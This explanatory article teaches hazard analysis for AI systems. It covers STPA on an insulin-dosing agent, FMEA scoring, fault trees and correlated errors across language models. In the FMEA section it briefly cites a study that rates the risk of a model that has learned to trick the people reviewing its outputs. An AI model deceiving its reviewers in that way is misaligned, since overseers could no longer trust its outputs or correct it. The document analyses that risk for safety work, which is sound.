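# Hazard analysis for AI systems: STPA and related methods for acute and chronic harms

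## Hazards, losses and the difference between acute and chronic harm

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers work out, before an accident, how a system could cause harm. They do this for systems such as aircraft, nuclear power plants, chemical works and medical devices. They list the dangerous conditions and the ways each could come about, then turn that list into design requirements.

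Engineers can choose from several hazard analysis methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, they ask how each part of a system could break. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they look for deviations from what the designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest. In four steps, its users model who or what controls the system and look for ways in which that control could become unsafe.

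These methods were developed for systems that people deliberately designed, including the rules the software followed. An AI system's behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody specifies it in advance. AI systems also cause chronic harm, which develops over months of use without any accident, such as the gradual loss of a skill. Occupational physicians know this kind of harm better than most hazard analysts do.

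### When engineers do the analysis

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, recommend starting the analysis at concept development, when a team has settled little beyond the system's purpose. They cite a 1984 report on aircraft procurement in which Frola and Miller claimed that teams make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions at that stage. The case for starting early doesn't depend on the exact figure, which is old and specific to aircraft. Changing a design costs far more after the system is built, and late fixes tend to be protective devices added to a system that remains dangerous.

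Starting the analysis early limits the choice of method, because the older techniques need a fairly detailed design. As the design firms up, the team repeats the analysis in finer detail and uses the results to write test plans. The analysis continues after launch, when the same results help operators decide what to monitor.

### Loss, hazard, safety constraint and risk

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Death and injury are the usual examples. Leveson and Thomas also include damage to property or the environment, mission failure, leaks of sensitive information and ruined reputations, and they let stakeholders decide which losses matter. The lasting loss of a skill can therefore count too, if a stakeholder finds it unacceptable.

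A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. For a gas boiler in a family house, for example, the loss is that someone in the house dies of carbon monoxide poisoning, and the hazard is that the gas collects in rooms that people use. On many days this would cause no harm because a window is open or everyone is out, but in the worst case the windows are shut and the family is asleep.

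Leveson and Thomas give some rules for stating hazards, and the boiler shows why they bother:

- A hazard has to be something the designers can influence. They can't do anything about a cold night on which people shut their windows, but they can do something about the gas.
- A hazard is a state of the whole system, and a broken part is only one possible cause of it. If the team writes down "blocked flue" as the hazard, it may never think of the kitchen extractor fan that pulls fumes back into the room while every component works as intended.
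- A hazard is a state that nobody ever wants. "The boiler is burning gas" could lead to poisoning, but a boiler that never burns gas heats nothing.

A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard. The quickest way to write one is to negate the hazard, as in "carbon monoxide must not collect in occupied rooms." A second kind of constraint applies if the first fails. If carbon monoxide does collect, something must detect it in time for people to get out. Leveson and Thomas want constraints to leave out specific solutions, such as an alarm or a flue, because a team that names a solution this early may overlook a better one.

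Risk combines the severity of a loss with its probability, in its simplest form by multiplying them. Two houses can have the same hazard but very different risks if one owner services the boiler every year and the other never does. Engineers often write safety requirements as probabilities. One example from an aviation standard is that a total loss of wheel braking during landing or an abandoned take-off should happen less than five times in ten million flights.

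Leveson and Thomas distrust likelihood estimates for modern systems. Engineers can measure the failure rates of hardware parts, but software has no comparable rate, and people are poor at guessing the likelihood of rare events. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. One bad estimate doesn't show that estimating is useless, and a team with forty constraints and money for ten still has to choose among them. Leveson and Thomas would rank the constraints by the losses they trace back to, which accounts for severity but not likelihood.

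### Acute and chronic harm

The boiler can kill a family in one night, while other harms take years. The terms for this difference, "acute" and "chronic", come from toxicology. *Explanatory dictionary of key terms in toxicology* (Nordberg, Duffus and Templeton, 2007), prepared for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), applies both terms to exposures and to effects. An acute exposure is a single dose or a very short one. An acute effect follows it quickly, usually within 24 hours and at most within about 14 days, and then ends. A chronic exposure continues over a long period, often a large part of a lifetime. A chronic effect develops slowly, lasts a long time, or both.

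That last definition is broad. IUPAC's current entry, *chronic effect*, still covers an effect that develops rapidly and then lasts, so a permanent injury from a single accident would qualify. For hazard analysis, it is more useful to ask how many events the harm takes, because that determines what there is to prevent. Acute harm, then, is harm that follows from one event or a short sequence of events, usually soon afterwards. Chronic harm is harm that builds up through repeated or continued exposure and that no single event is enough to cause. Exposure is how much of a potentially harmful influence a person or institution receives, measured by intensity, frequency and duration.

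Chronic harm is easy to miss while it is happening. Nordberg and colleagues give the example of heavy drinking, which kills brain cells. People have a large reserve of these cells, so the gradual loss may not show until more die with age and dementia sets in early.

### One substance, two limits

The same agent can cause both acute and chronic harm. Benzene, a solvent and component of petrol, is a well-documented example. According to the *Substance Safety Data Sheet, Benzene* from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, a person who breathes a high concentration may feel giddy, breathless or drunk, and in severe cases has convulsions and loses consciousness. Repeated or prolonged exposure, even at relatively low concentrations, may lead to blood disorders ranging from anaemia to leukaemia, many of them without symptoms.

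The British government's toxicological overview *Benzene* lists headache and weakness at 50 to 150 parts per million (ppm) over five hours, and danger to life at 7,500 ppm over half an hour. It lists no observable effect at 25 ppm over eight hours. Someone who judged benzene only by how workers felt at the end of the day would call 25 ppm safe and miss any chronic harm.

OSHA allows one twenty-fifth of that. It sets a limit of 1 ppm averaged over an eight-hour workday for long-term effects, and a short-term exposure limit of 5 ppm averaged over any 15 minutes. Employers are responsible for meeting both limits under the regulation, which is published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

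Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains the reason for having two limits in HSE's *EH40/2005 Workplace exposure limits* (2018). Some effects need prolonged or accumulated exposure, and the eight-hour limit controls those by restricting how much a worker takes in over a shift. Others can follow a brief exposure, and the short-term limit is there for them. The eight-hour average is a simple sum. If a worker spends $T_1$ hours at concentration $C_1$, $T_2$ hours at $C_2$ and so on within 24 hours, then

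$$\text{eight-hour average} = \frac{C_1T_1 + C_2T_2 + \dots + C_nT_n}{8}$$

Neither American limit can replace the other. A worker who spends 15 minutes at 20 ppm and the rest of an eight-hour shift in clean air is exposed to four times the short-term limit of 5 ppm, but averages only about 0.6 ppm over the shift, which is within the long-term limit of 1 ppm. A worker who spends all eight hours at 2 ppm stays below the short-term limit but averages twice the long-term limit.

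Both limits are averages, and HSE warns that frequent bursts of exposure lasting less than 15 minutes can harm a worker without exceeding either. The long-term average is also calculated separately for each day, so time off does not lower it. In one of HSE's worked examples, an operator works five 12-hour shifts and then rests for seven days, but the result is the same as it would be without the week off.

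Setting exposure limits involves judgement. HSE's 2018 list has the same long-term limit for benzene as OSHA's, but no short-term limit. In such cases HSE recommends using three times the long-term limit, which for benzene would be 3 ppm, compared with OSHA's short-term limit of 5 ppm. For substances that cause cancer, staying under the limit is not enough, and employers must reduce exposure to as low a level as is reasonably practicable, according to HSE's *Workplace exposure limits*.

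### Delayed harm and weakening safeguards

People often confuse chronic harm with two other things that also take time.

Delayed harm from a single event is different from chronic harm. IUPAC (2025) defines a *delayed effect* as a consequence that appears after a latent period, once the exposure has ended. Cancer is the standard example, and Nordberg and colleagues put the gap between exposure and disease at up to 40 years. Harm is delayed rather than chronic if one exposure would have been enough to cause it, in which case preventing that exposure would have prevented the harm. Chronic harm depends on the total exposure, and a single exposure would have caused none.

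Carcinogens blur the line between acute and chronic harm, because any one exposure could start a tumour and each may add a little to the chance of one. Nobody can then tell which exposure caused the tumour, and the sensible response, as with chronic harm, is to limit total exposure. Long gaps between exposure and disease also make causes hard to establish. Laboratory rats and mice live for about two years, so experimenters must give very large doses to see tumours in that time, and those doses may overwhelm bodily defences that cope well with the amounts people encounter.

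The other is the gradual weakening of a system's safeguards. Leveson and Thomas describe a tank in which moisture causes corrosion, which weakens the metal until the tank bursts at its ordinary operating pressure. The corrosion may take years, but the harm to people nearby is acute. The damage built up in the tank rather than in people, so the remedy is to inspect the tank. Limiting how long people spend near it would only reduce the chance that someone is there when it bursts.

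### The same distinctions in an AI system

AI researchers tend to sort harms by what they damage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, summarise one such list, by Weidinger and colleagues, with separate categories for privacy harms, misinformation and users' over-reliance on models. The list is useful for remembering what can go wrong, but it doesn't sort harms by how quickly they happen. A leak of medical records can cause damage in an afternoon, while over-reliance usually takes months to develop.

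The cases below are invented, and all concern the same AI assistant, which helps hospital doctors prescribe drugs and plan follow-up care.

| Kind | What happens | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Acute harm | The assistant suggests ten times the right dose, the doctor accepts it and the patient dies that night. | Stopping that one prescription |
| Chronic harm | Doctors accept its dose calculations every day for two years and lose the ability to do them unaided. | Limiting how much of the work doctors hand over, or making them practise |
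| Delayed harm from one event | The assistant leaves one scan out of a patient's follow-up plan, and the tumour it would have shown comes to light three years later. | Catching that one omission |
| Weakening safeguards | Pharmacists check every suggestion at first, find hardly any errors, and after a year wave most of them through. | Checking the checkers, for instance by planting known errors |

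Chronic harm can also make acute harm more likely. A doctor who can no longer work out a dose after two years of using an assistant has suffered a loss, and is also less able to catch the assistant's errors, which makes a fatal overdose more likely. An analyst who records the lost skill only as a chronic harm, or only as a cause of overdoses, will probably miss the other effect.

All four cases are harder to rule out in advance because the assistant's behaviour is learned. A thermostat's programmer writes the rule that turns the heating on below 19 degrees, but the assistant's developers write no such rule for doses. They choose the training data, perhaps millions of past prescriptions and a great deal of medical text, and an objective, which scores outputs, for example by how closely they match an experienced doctor's decisions or how highly human raters marked them. A training program then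 adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, in small steps that improve the score. The final numbers determine how the model chooses a dose. The developers also choose the tests, and they learn how the model behaves mainly by observing its answers.

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt whether observing behaviour can ever give strong enough safety guarantees, especially for more autonomous systems. Some of them work on interpretability, the attempt to work out what procedure a model is following from its internal computations. Until that succeeds, a hospital can set the constraint that its assistant must never suggest a lethal dose, but its engineers will have no line of code to check the constraint against.

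## How STPA works, with an automated insulin pump as the example

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed STAMP in 2004. According to STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system. A broken part can cause this, but some accidents involve no broken part.

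### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of failures, each setting off the next, as in the case of the corroded tank. To prevent the accident, they make one of the failures less likely or put a barrier after it. They can study the parts one at a time and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this assumes each part behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole system, and that the parts don't influence one another through feedback loops. They accept that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment, but they think the assumptions often fail for systems that depend on software, because software lets many more parts affect each other.

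Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they shook, and the sensors sent a brief signal. The software treated this as a landing and stopped the engines about 40 metres up. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, goes through the parts in turn. The vibration was within the design limits, the sensors reported it as required, and the computer responded as specified. The lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h. (Nobody has recovered the wreck, so this is the likeliest account and not a proven one.)

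Engineers expected the legs to produce false signals, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. Its developers had it start early to even out the load on the processor.

The same thing can happen to pilots. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels didn't register the landing. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, therefore stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. This sped the aircraft up, and it hit a highway embankment.

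Leveson responds to accidents like these by treating safety as a control problem. Safety depends on how the parts interact, so something has to keep those interactions within limits. Air traffic control does this for aircraft. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many planes would arrive at Heathrow at five o'clock, even if each one worked well.

The basic unit in STAMP is a control loop. A controller sends commands, called control actions, to the process it controls and receives feedback about what happened. It chooses commands using a control algorithm, which for a person means training, procedures and habits, and a process model, which represents the state of the process. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, while a software controller's is a set of stored values and estimates. The lander's process model placed the spacecraft on the ground when it was still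 in the air, and the Moscow pilots believed the reversers were open when they were not.

Thomas lists four conditions for control, which he takes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of how it behaves. If one of these is missing, control can fail even if all the equipment works.

STAMP may be too broad for any accident to prove it wrong. Leveson and Thomas count maintenance, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as forms of control, and almost any accident involves a lapse in one of those. A fairer test is whether analysts who use it find dangers they would otherwise have missed.

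### The pump

Insulin lowers blood sugar, and many people with diabetes have to inject it. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which damages the body over years. Too much can make blood sugar dangerously low within hours, which can cause confusion, seizures, loss of consciousness or death. The example below deals only with low blood sugar, which is an acute harm.

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose monitor worn on the body, an insulin pump and a program that sets the doses. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a Canadian research project in which the program learns to set doses by reinforcement learning. The program, called an agent, tries out actions and receives a score for the results, and a training procedure adjusts it towards actions that score higher. The project's researchers want doses that suit each patient, because standard doses come from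 clinical trials, which often leave out members of minority groups and people with other illnesses.

The pump was one of three cases behind PHASE, an adaptation of STPA for AI systems. The lead author analysed it with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom was developing algorithms for insulin dosing. The design was still at the research stage, and they had no experience of patients using it. The paper summarises their analysis and prints only some of the entries, so this example includes extra ones for illustration, marked "added".

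### Step 1: Define the losses, the boundary and the hazards

The team begins by listing the stakeholders and what each of them values. Rismani and colleagues list ten stakeholders, including the patient, the main caregiver, the sensor manufacturer and the provincial government, which might subsidise the device. From these values they derive four losses, which are death or injury, reduced quality of life, lost efficiency and lost money. Only death or injury (L-1) matters for this example.

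The next step is to set the system boundary, which Leveson and Thomas draw around whatever the designers have some control over. In this example, the system includes the monitor, the agent, the pump and the patient's blood sugar. A skipped dinner and an empty house at night are outside the boundary, but the designers still have to consider them because the worst case consists of conditions like these.

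As with the boiler, the hazard has to be a state of the whole system that the designers can influence and that nobody ever wants. The handbook also has rules about wording:

- A hazard names the system, the condition to prevent and the losses it can lead to.
- It doesn't use words such as "unsafe" or "accidental". "The pump is in an unsafe state" leaves open what the team has to prevent.
- The list should have no more than about seven to ten hazards, because reviewers have trouble spotting what is missing from a long one. The team can split a broad hazard into more specific ones later.

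Rismani and colleagues give two hazards: the artificial pancreas provides a larger dose than the patient needs at a given time, or a smaller one. Both describe something the device does. A dose can be right when the pump delivers it and still leave the patient unconscious if they then miss a meal. A hazard that describes the patient's condition covers this case as well:

> H-1 (added): The patient's blood sugar is below the limit their doctor has set [L-1].

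Negating the hazard gives the first safety constraint, that the patient's blood sugar must not fall below the limit. The second constraint is that if it does, something must detect the fall and raise it again before the patient is harmed.

The team would split H-1 into more specific hazards by asking what needs controlling. This includes the size and timing of each dose, and the amount of earlier insulin still working in the body. The last is the easiest to forget and matters most in the scenarios below.

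### Step 2: Draw the control structure

The control structure is a diagram with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. The diagram shows only what information can pass between the parts, not the cables or radio links that carry it. An arrow doesn't mean that a controller will always send the command or that the recipient will always obey it.

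For the pump, a small version looks like this in words:

| From | To | What passes between them | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Pump | Command: amount of insulin | Paper |
| Agent | Pump | Command: time of delivery | Paper |
| Agent | Pump | Command: suspend delivery | Added |
| Pump | Patient | Command: deliver insulin | Paper |
| Patient, through the monitor | Agent | Feedback: blood sugar | Paper |
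| Pump | Agent | Feedback: amount actually delivered | Added |
| Patient | Agent | Feedback: meals, exercise, insulin from other sources | Added |

Rismani and colleagues count glucose monitoring as a control action. By the handbook's definitions it is feedback, because control involves making decisions to reach a goal and the monitor only reports glucose levels. Leveson and Thomas say such mix-ups rarely affect the results. An analyst who treats a command as feedback won't consider in step 3 what happens if the command is missing, but will find the same problem in step 4 when considering missing feedback.

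The added feedback comes from a procedure in the handbook. The team takes a controller's responsibility, works out what information the controller needs to fulfil it, and looks for a source of that information. The agent is responsible for holding back insulin when blood sugar is low or heading that way. It needs the current level and its direction, which the monitor can provide. It also needs a measure of how much earlier insulin is still working and a way to detect whether the patient has eaten. The agent could keep a tally of its own commands to track the insulin, but the tally would be wrong whenever the pump failed to carry one out. Rismani and colleagues note that the patient has no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the agent, so the team finds a gap in the meal information while drawing the diagram.

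Applying Ashby's conditions reveals another weakness. A pump that holds only insulin can lower blood sugar but can't raise it, and injected insulin goes on working for hours. The agent can prevent low blood sugar only by holding back insulin early enough. None of the four control actions in the paper is a command to stop. Setting the next dose to zero wouldn't interrupt one already under way, so the table adds a command to suspend delivery.

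### Step 3: Identify unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen:

1. The controller doesn't give a command that the situation calls for.
2. It gives a command that is dangerous in that situation.
3. It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

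The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time. A command such as "start" has no duration, so the team would consider whether the matching "stop" command could come too early or too late. A command of the wrong size counts as the second type.

A complete UCA has five parts, as in "The agent sets a new dose when the patient already has all the insulin they need [H-1]." The source is the agent, the type is providing the command, and the control action is setting a new dose. The context is that the patient already has all the insulin they need, and [H-1] is the link to the hazard.

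The entry has to include the context in which the command is dangerous, because a command that was dangerous in every situation would never get into the design. The context must also describe the actual conditions. "When the agent's estimate of the patient's insulin is too low" would be a mistake, because it gives a cause of the UCA, and causes belong in step 4.

Here is one UCA of each type that can cause low blood sugar. The team negates each UCA to get a constraint on the controller, as it did with the hazard.

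| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the controller | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not suspend delivery when the patient's blood sugar is falling towards the limit [H-1]. | The agent must suspend delivery when the patient's blood sugar is falling towards the limit. | Added |
| Provided | The agent sets a new dose when the patient already has all the insulin they need [H-1]. | The agent must not set a new dose when the patient already has all the insulin they need. | Paper (too large a dose); context added |
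| Wrong time | The pump delivers a mealtime dose when the patient's blood sugar is already coming down after the meal [H-1]. | The pump must deliver a mealtime dose within *X* minutes of the meal or not at all. | Paper (delivery at the wrong time); context added |
| Wrong duration | The pump continues delivering insulin after the patient has received the amount the agent set [H-1]. | The pump must stop once the patient has received the amount the agent set. | Added |

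Doctors and engineers would have to work out *X*. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in their examples when they don't yet have a figure, so the analysis can continue without one.

Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions for the pump, covering both high and low blood sugar. The examples they print are broader than the handbook recommends. One is that the agent sets too large a dose, without specifying the circumstances that make it too large.

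Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete, meaning that there is no fifth way for a command to be unsafe. This claim covers only the categories. A team can fill in every column and still miss a UCA because nobody thought of its context, such as a patient fasting during Ramadan.

A UCA stays on the list even if the design has a safeguard against it. If the pump sounds an alarm when blood sugar is low, the alarm may fail or the patient may sleep through it. Even if the alarm always worked, nobody would want an agent that gives overdoses.

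### Step 4: Find the loss scenarios

In the last step, the team works out what could cause each UCA. Leveson and Thomas sort these causes by where they arise. The controller may physically fail, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may send it a bad command, or its process model may be wrong. The team also looks for ways a safe command could be carried out incorrectly, such as a valve sticking open and turning a correct dose into an overdose.

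Rismani and colleagues give brief headings for seven causes that apply across many of their UCAs. The causes include poor training of the agent, a badly designed reward, a faulty monitor, a monitor that takes readings more or less often than expected, and damage to the pump or its tubes. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list separate factors, because a list doesn't show how the factors combine. They want each scenario to describe how the loss comes about.

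Both scenarios below explain how the agent could set a new dose when the patient already has enough insulin. This report adds both, though the first builds on a cause given in the paper, how often the monitor takes readings.

In the first, the agent works from a stale sensor reading. At one in the morning the patient's blood sugar is high, at 12 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and the agent sets a dose to lower it. The monitor then stops sending readings, but the software keeps passing on the last one as if it were new. By two o'clock the patient's blood sugar is 9 and falling, but the agent still receives a reading of 12 and sets another dose. Together, the two doses bring the sleeping patient's blood sugar below their limit of 4 by four o'clock.

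The team can't stop there, because Leveson and Thomas require a scenario about bad feedback to explain why the feedback was bad. Perhaps the patient rolled over and blocked the radio signal, or perhaps the monitor takes readings less often than the agent's developers assumed. Different causes need different fixes, but two constraints apply to all of them:

- The agent must not set a dose using a reading more than *X* minutes old.
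- If no newer reading arrives, the pump must switch to a rate of delivery that is unlikely to cause low blood sugar.

If *X* is too small, the pump will keep cutting back after harmless interruptions, and the patient will get too little insulin. The team therefore has to check each constraint against the other hazards.

In the second scenario, every reading is recent and correct, but the agent's process model is wrong. The patient injects insulin with a pen before dinner and doesn't tell anyone. Insulin takes time to work, so their blood sugar is still high when the agent takes its next reading. The agent's estimate of the insulin in the patient's body includes only the doses the agent set, so the agent sets a full dose on top of the injection. Later that evening the patient collapses.

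The resulting constraint is that the agent must account for insulin from every source before it sets a dose. The control structure in the paper gives the patient no way to report an injection, so the agent can't meet this constraint until the team goes back to step 2 and adds a way to report injections. The constraint is deliberately broad enough to allow different solutions. The patient could enter the injection on a phone, or the pen could report it automatically. If the team chooses the phone, it also has to work through the scenario in which the patient forgets to enter the injection.

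### Why STPA assigns no probabilities

At the end of the analysis, the team has hazards, UCAs, scenarios and constraints, each linked to the losses it concerns. The team deliberately doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, because STPA is a worst-case method meant at this stage to find behaviour that the design should prevent. Leveson and Thomas don't want analysts to argue, for example, about whether the patient would probably wake up in time.

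They also doubt that the estimates would be any good. Besides their general distrust of guesses about rare events, they object to the way analysts combine probabilities. To find the probability of two events happening together, an analyst can multiply their separate probabilities only if the events are independent. In general,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ once $A$ has happened. The aircraft in Leveson and Thomas's battery example also had a system for clearing smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction, the unit that powered the smoke-clearing system shut down as well, so its valves couldn't move. An analyst who multiplied the probability of a battery fault by the usual probability of losing that power would have got a reassuringly small number. In fact the second event was almost certain once the first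 had happened.

The same could happen with the pump. Suppose, using invented figures, that the monitor stops reporting for an hour or more on one night in 100, and that hard exercise leaves the patient unusually sensitive to insulin on one night in 100. If the two were independent, they would coincide on one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But sweat can loosen the monitor. If it stops reporting on half the nights after hard exercise, they coincide on one night in 200, or nearly twice a year.

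Leveson and Thomas also argue that probabilities make sense only for events that vary at random, and that software and people don't behave that way. A worn bearing may fail today or next year, but a programming error is there from the start and has the same effect whenever the same inputs occur. Past data are little help when a new system differs from earlier ones. Leveson and Thomas say they have seen teams on real projects dismiss hazards early on as marginal or extremely unlikely, only for STPA to find plausible ways for them to occur. They don't say how often this happened.

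The argument about randomness is weaker for the pump than for many other systems, because meals, exercise and sensor faults vary even though the software may respond the same way every time. Developers could run the agent on thousands of simulated patients and count the nights on which blood sugar fell below the limit. This would estimate how often that happens, but only for patients like the simulated ones. Rismani and colleagues warn that the training environment may leave out under-represented groups. A simulation would also miss the pen injection unless somebody had thought to include it, and step 4 is a good way to identify it.

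Leaving out probabilities makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas recommend ranking results by the losses they lead to, but this doesn't help with the pump. Rismani and colleagues link both of their hazards to all four losses, so all 17 UCAs lead to the same losses and rank equally. In the example here, every UCA leads to death or injury. Rismani and colleagues tell analysts to prioritise their findings when they write safety requirements, but their guideline doesn't cover how to write them.

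In practice the team will still have to choose which causes to address first. If an unreported injection causes an overdose every week somewhere among the pump's users, and a sticking valve causes one every ten years, the injection should come first. Without agreed estimates, engineers will probably rely on their own impressions of what is likely. These are the guesses that Leveson and Thomas distrust, and nobody can challenge them because they won't have been written down.

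A team could instead finish the STPA without probabilities, so that it doesn't discard any scenario for seeming unlikely, and then add frequencies where it has data. A trial of the monitor would show how often it stops sending readings at night. The team may have to leave the frequency of unreported injections blank until patients have used the pump at home.

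## Failure modes, fault trees and guide words applied to learned components

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and HAZOP all predate STPA, and engineers in many industries already know how to use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission both require fault trees, according to *PFL* (2023), a paper on fault tree logic. FMEA and fault trees also estimate how often things go wrong, which STPA deliberately does not do. Such estimates are hard to get for a learned component, and people can easily misread them.

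### FMEA and the risk priority number

In FMEA, a team goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step, and lists the ways each one could fail, with causes and effects. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), which reports a head-to-head trial of such methods, describes the last step as scoring. The team rates each entry from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$), where a high $D$ means that existing checks will probably miss the failure. The risk priority number is the product:

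$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The team deals with the highest numbers first.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, tried this on a generic hospital process. A model marks possible tumours on a scan, and doctors use its output when they decide on treatment. The ratings are illustrative, and the paper warns against reusing them. These are the entries for a faulty prediction:

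| Cause | $O$ | $S$ | $D$ | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Input the model wasn't built for | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A model is non-robust if a slight change to its input can badly degrade its output. Mercolli and colleagues demonstrate this with a different model, which outlines the liver on CT scans. On test scans it scored 0.857 out of 1 for overlap with the correct outlines. They then made a barely visible change to a scan, calculated to increase the model's error, and the outline became clearly worse.

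No part of the model had broken. The same weights produced both the good outline and the bad one, so an engineer has no part to replace. The label "non-robust model" covers every scan error that originates in the model, and these errors may have little in common. Dividing the model into smaller parts is also difficult. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), practitioners reported that teams struggle to break learned systems into components and find the source of a problem.

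FMEA still works well for the equipment around the model. The hospital example has entries for a network failure and a wrong data format, which engineers can find and fix in the usual way. The score of 240 is also useful as a reason for the hospital not to rely on the model without a check, but it doesn't identify which scans to check most carefully.

A fatal fault with $S=10$, $O=2$ and $D=2$ has a risk priority number of 40, and so does a nuisance with $S=2$, $O=10$ and $D=2$. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022), a paper on electricity grids, warns that such ties can lead teams to overlook high-risk failures. It also criticizes the formula for giving all three ratings equal weight, and FMEA for ignoring relations between components.

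The ratings are also ranks, and multiplying ranks distorts the quantities behind them. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, the lowest occurrence rating means a frequency below 0.01 per cent and the highest means one above 5 per cent. The highest frequency is therefore at least 500 times the lowest, but it raises the score only tenfold. Mercolli and colleagues also ask whether multiplying the ratings is meaningful.

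FMEA scores for rare failures depend on guesswork. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to a model that has learned to trick the people who review its outputs, and rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. If severity and detection both get a 10, the product of the three ratings is 100, 200 or 300 depending on whether "low" means 1, 2 or 3, and nobody has the data to choose.

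### Fault trees and shared errors

In a fault tree, gates connect the accident at the top to the events that could produce it. Under an OR gate, any one of the events is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. The analyst stops at basic events, gives each a probability and calculates upwards. If two events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. For an OR gate, the calculation is

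$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

In *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023) calculate the probability that a seal fails. One branch of the fault tree requires two faults at once, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the AND gate multiplies them to get one in a million. The other branch requires a longer combination of faults and adds only about three in a trillion. The probability that the seal fails is therefore about one in a million if the faults are independent, though Jimenez-Roa and colleagues note that they aren't always.

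In the hospital's fault tree, an AND gate joins a faulty model output to a doctor's failure to notice it. Mercolli and colleagues treat this gate as a safety feature and would lower the detection rating if the doctor's check is good, though they advise against relying on a single barrier. But the model and the doctor are given the same scan, and a tired doctor is likely to miss a faint tumour that the model also misses. Multiplying their average error rates therefore underestimates the chance that both fail.

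A single model can also repeat its own error. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) builds a fault tree for a braking system that includes a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The paper explicitly assumes that the detector's results on different samples are independent over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a camera-based model misses a pedestrian in one image out of 100. If the errors were independent, it would miss the same pedestrian in ten consecutive images once in $10^{20}$ attempts. But the ten images are nearly identical, so if the model misses the pedestrian in the first because their coat matches the wall behind them, it will probably miss them in the tenth too.

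Adding more models gives less protection than multiplying their error rates would predict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

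All 15 were wrong together on 1.6 per cent of questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5 per cent, so even if each of the other 14 had been wrong half the time, independence would predict

$$0.095 \times 0.5^{14} \approx 0.000006$$

or about six questions in a million, compared with the 16 in a thousand that the benchmark found.

This is one benchmark on one country's law, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers in other datasets, with more agreement between more accurate models. Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two providers all failed on the same six of 46 science questions. The sample is small, and the paper acknowledges that faulty questions may explain some of the agreement.

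The standard way to handle dependent events in a fault tree is to add their common cause as an event that feeds both branches, as *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) describes. This works for two pumps that share a power supply. For two models, the common cause is a kind of input that both get wrong, and the analyst can add only the kinds already discovered.

A team can at least measure how much two models' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and finds the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Two independent models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time would score about 5 per cent at most, since both would be wrong on 1 per cent of questions and at least one on 19 per cent. A much higher score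 means the second model is a poor check on the first.

### What "occurrence" counts

Engineers can count a brake's failures per landing or a pump's failures per hour of running, but for a chat assistant they could count failures per answer, per conversation, per user or per year, and the choice can greatly change the failure rate.

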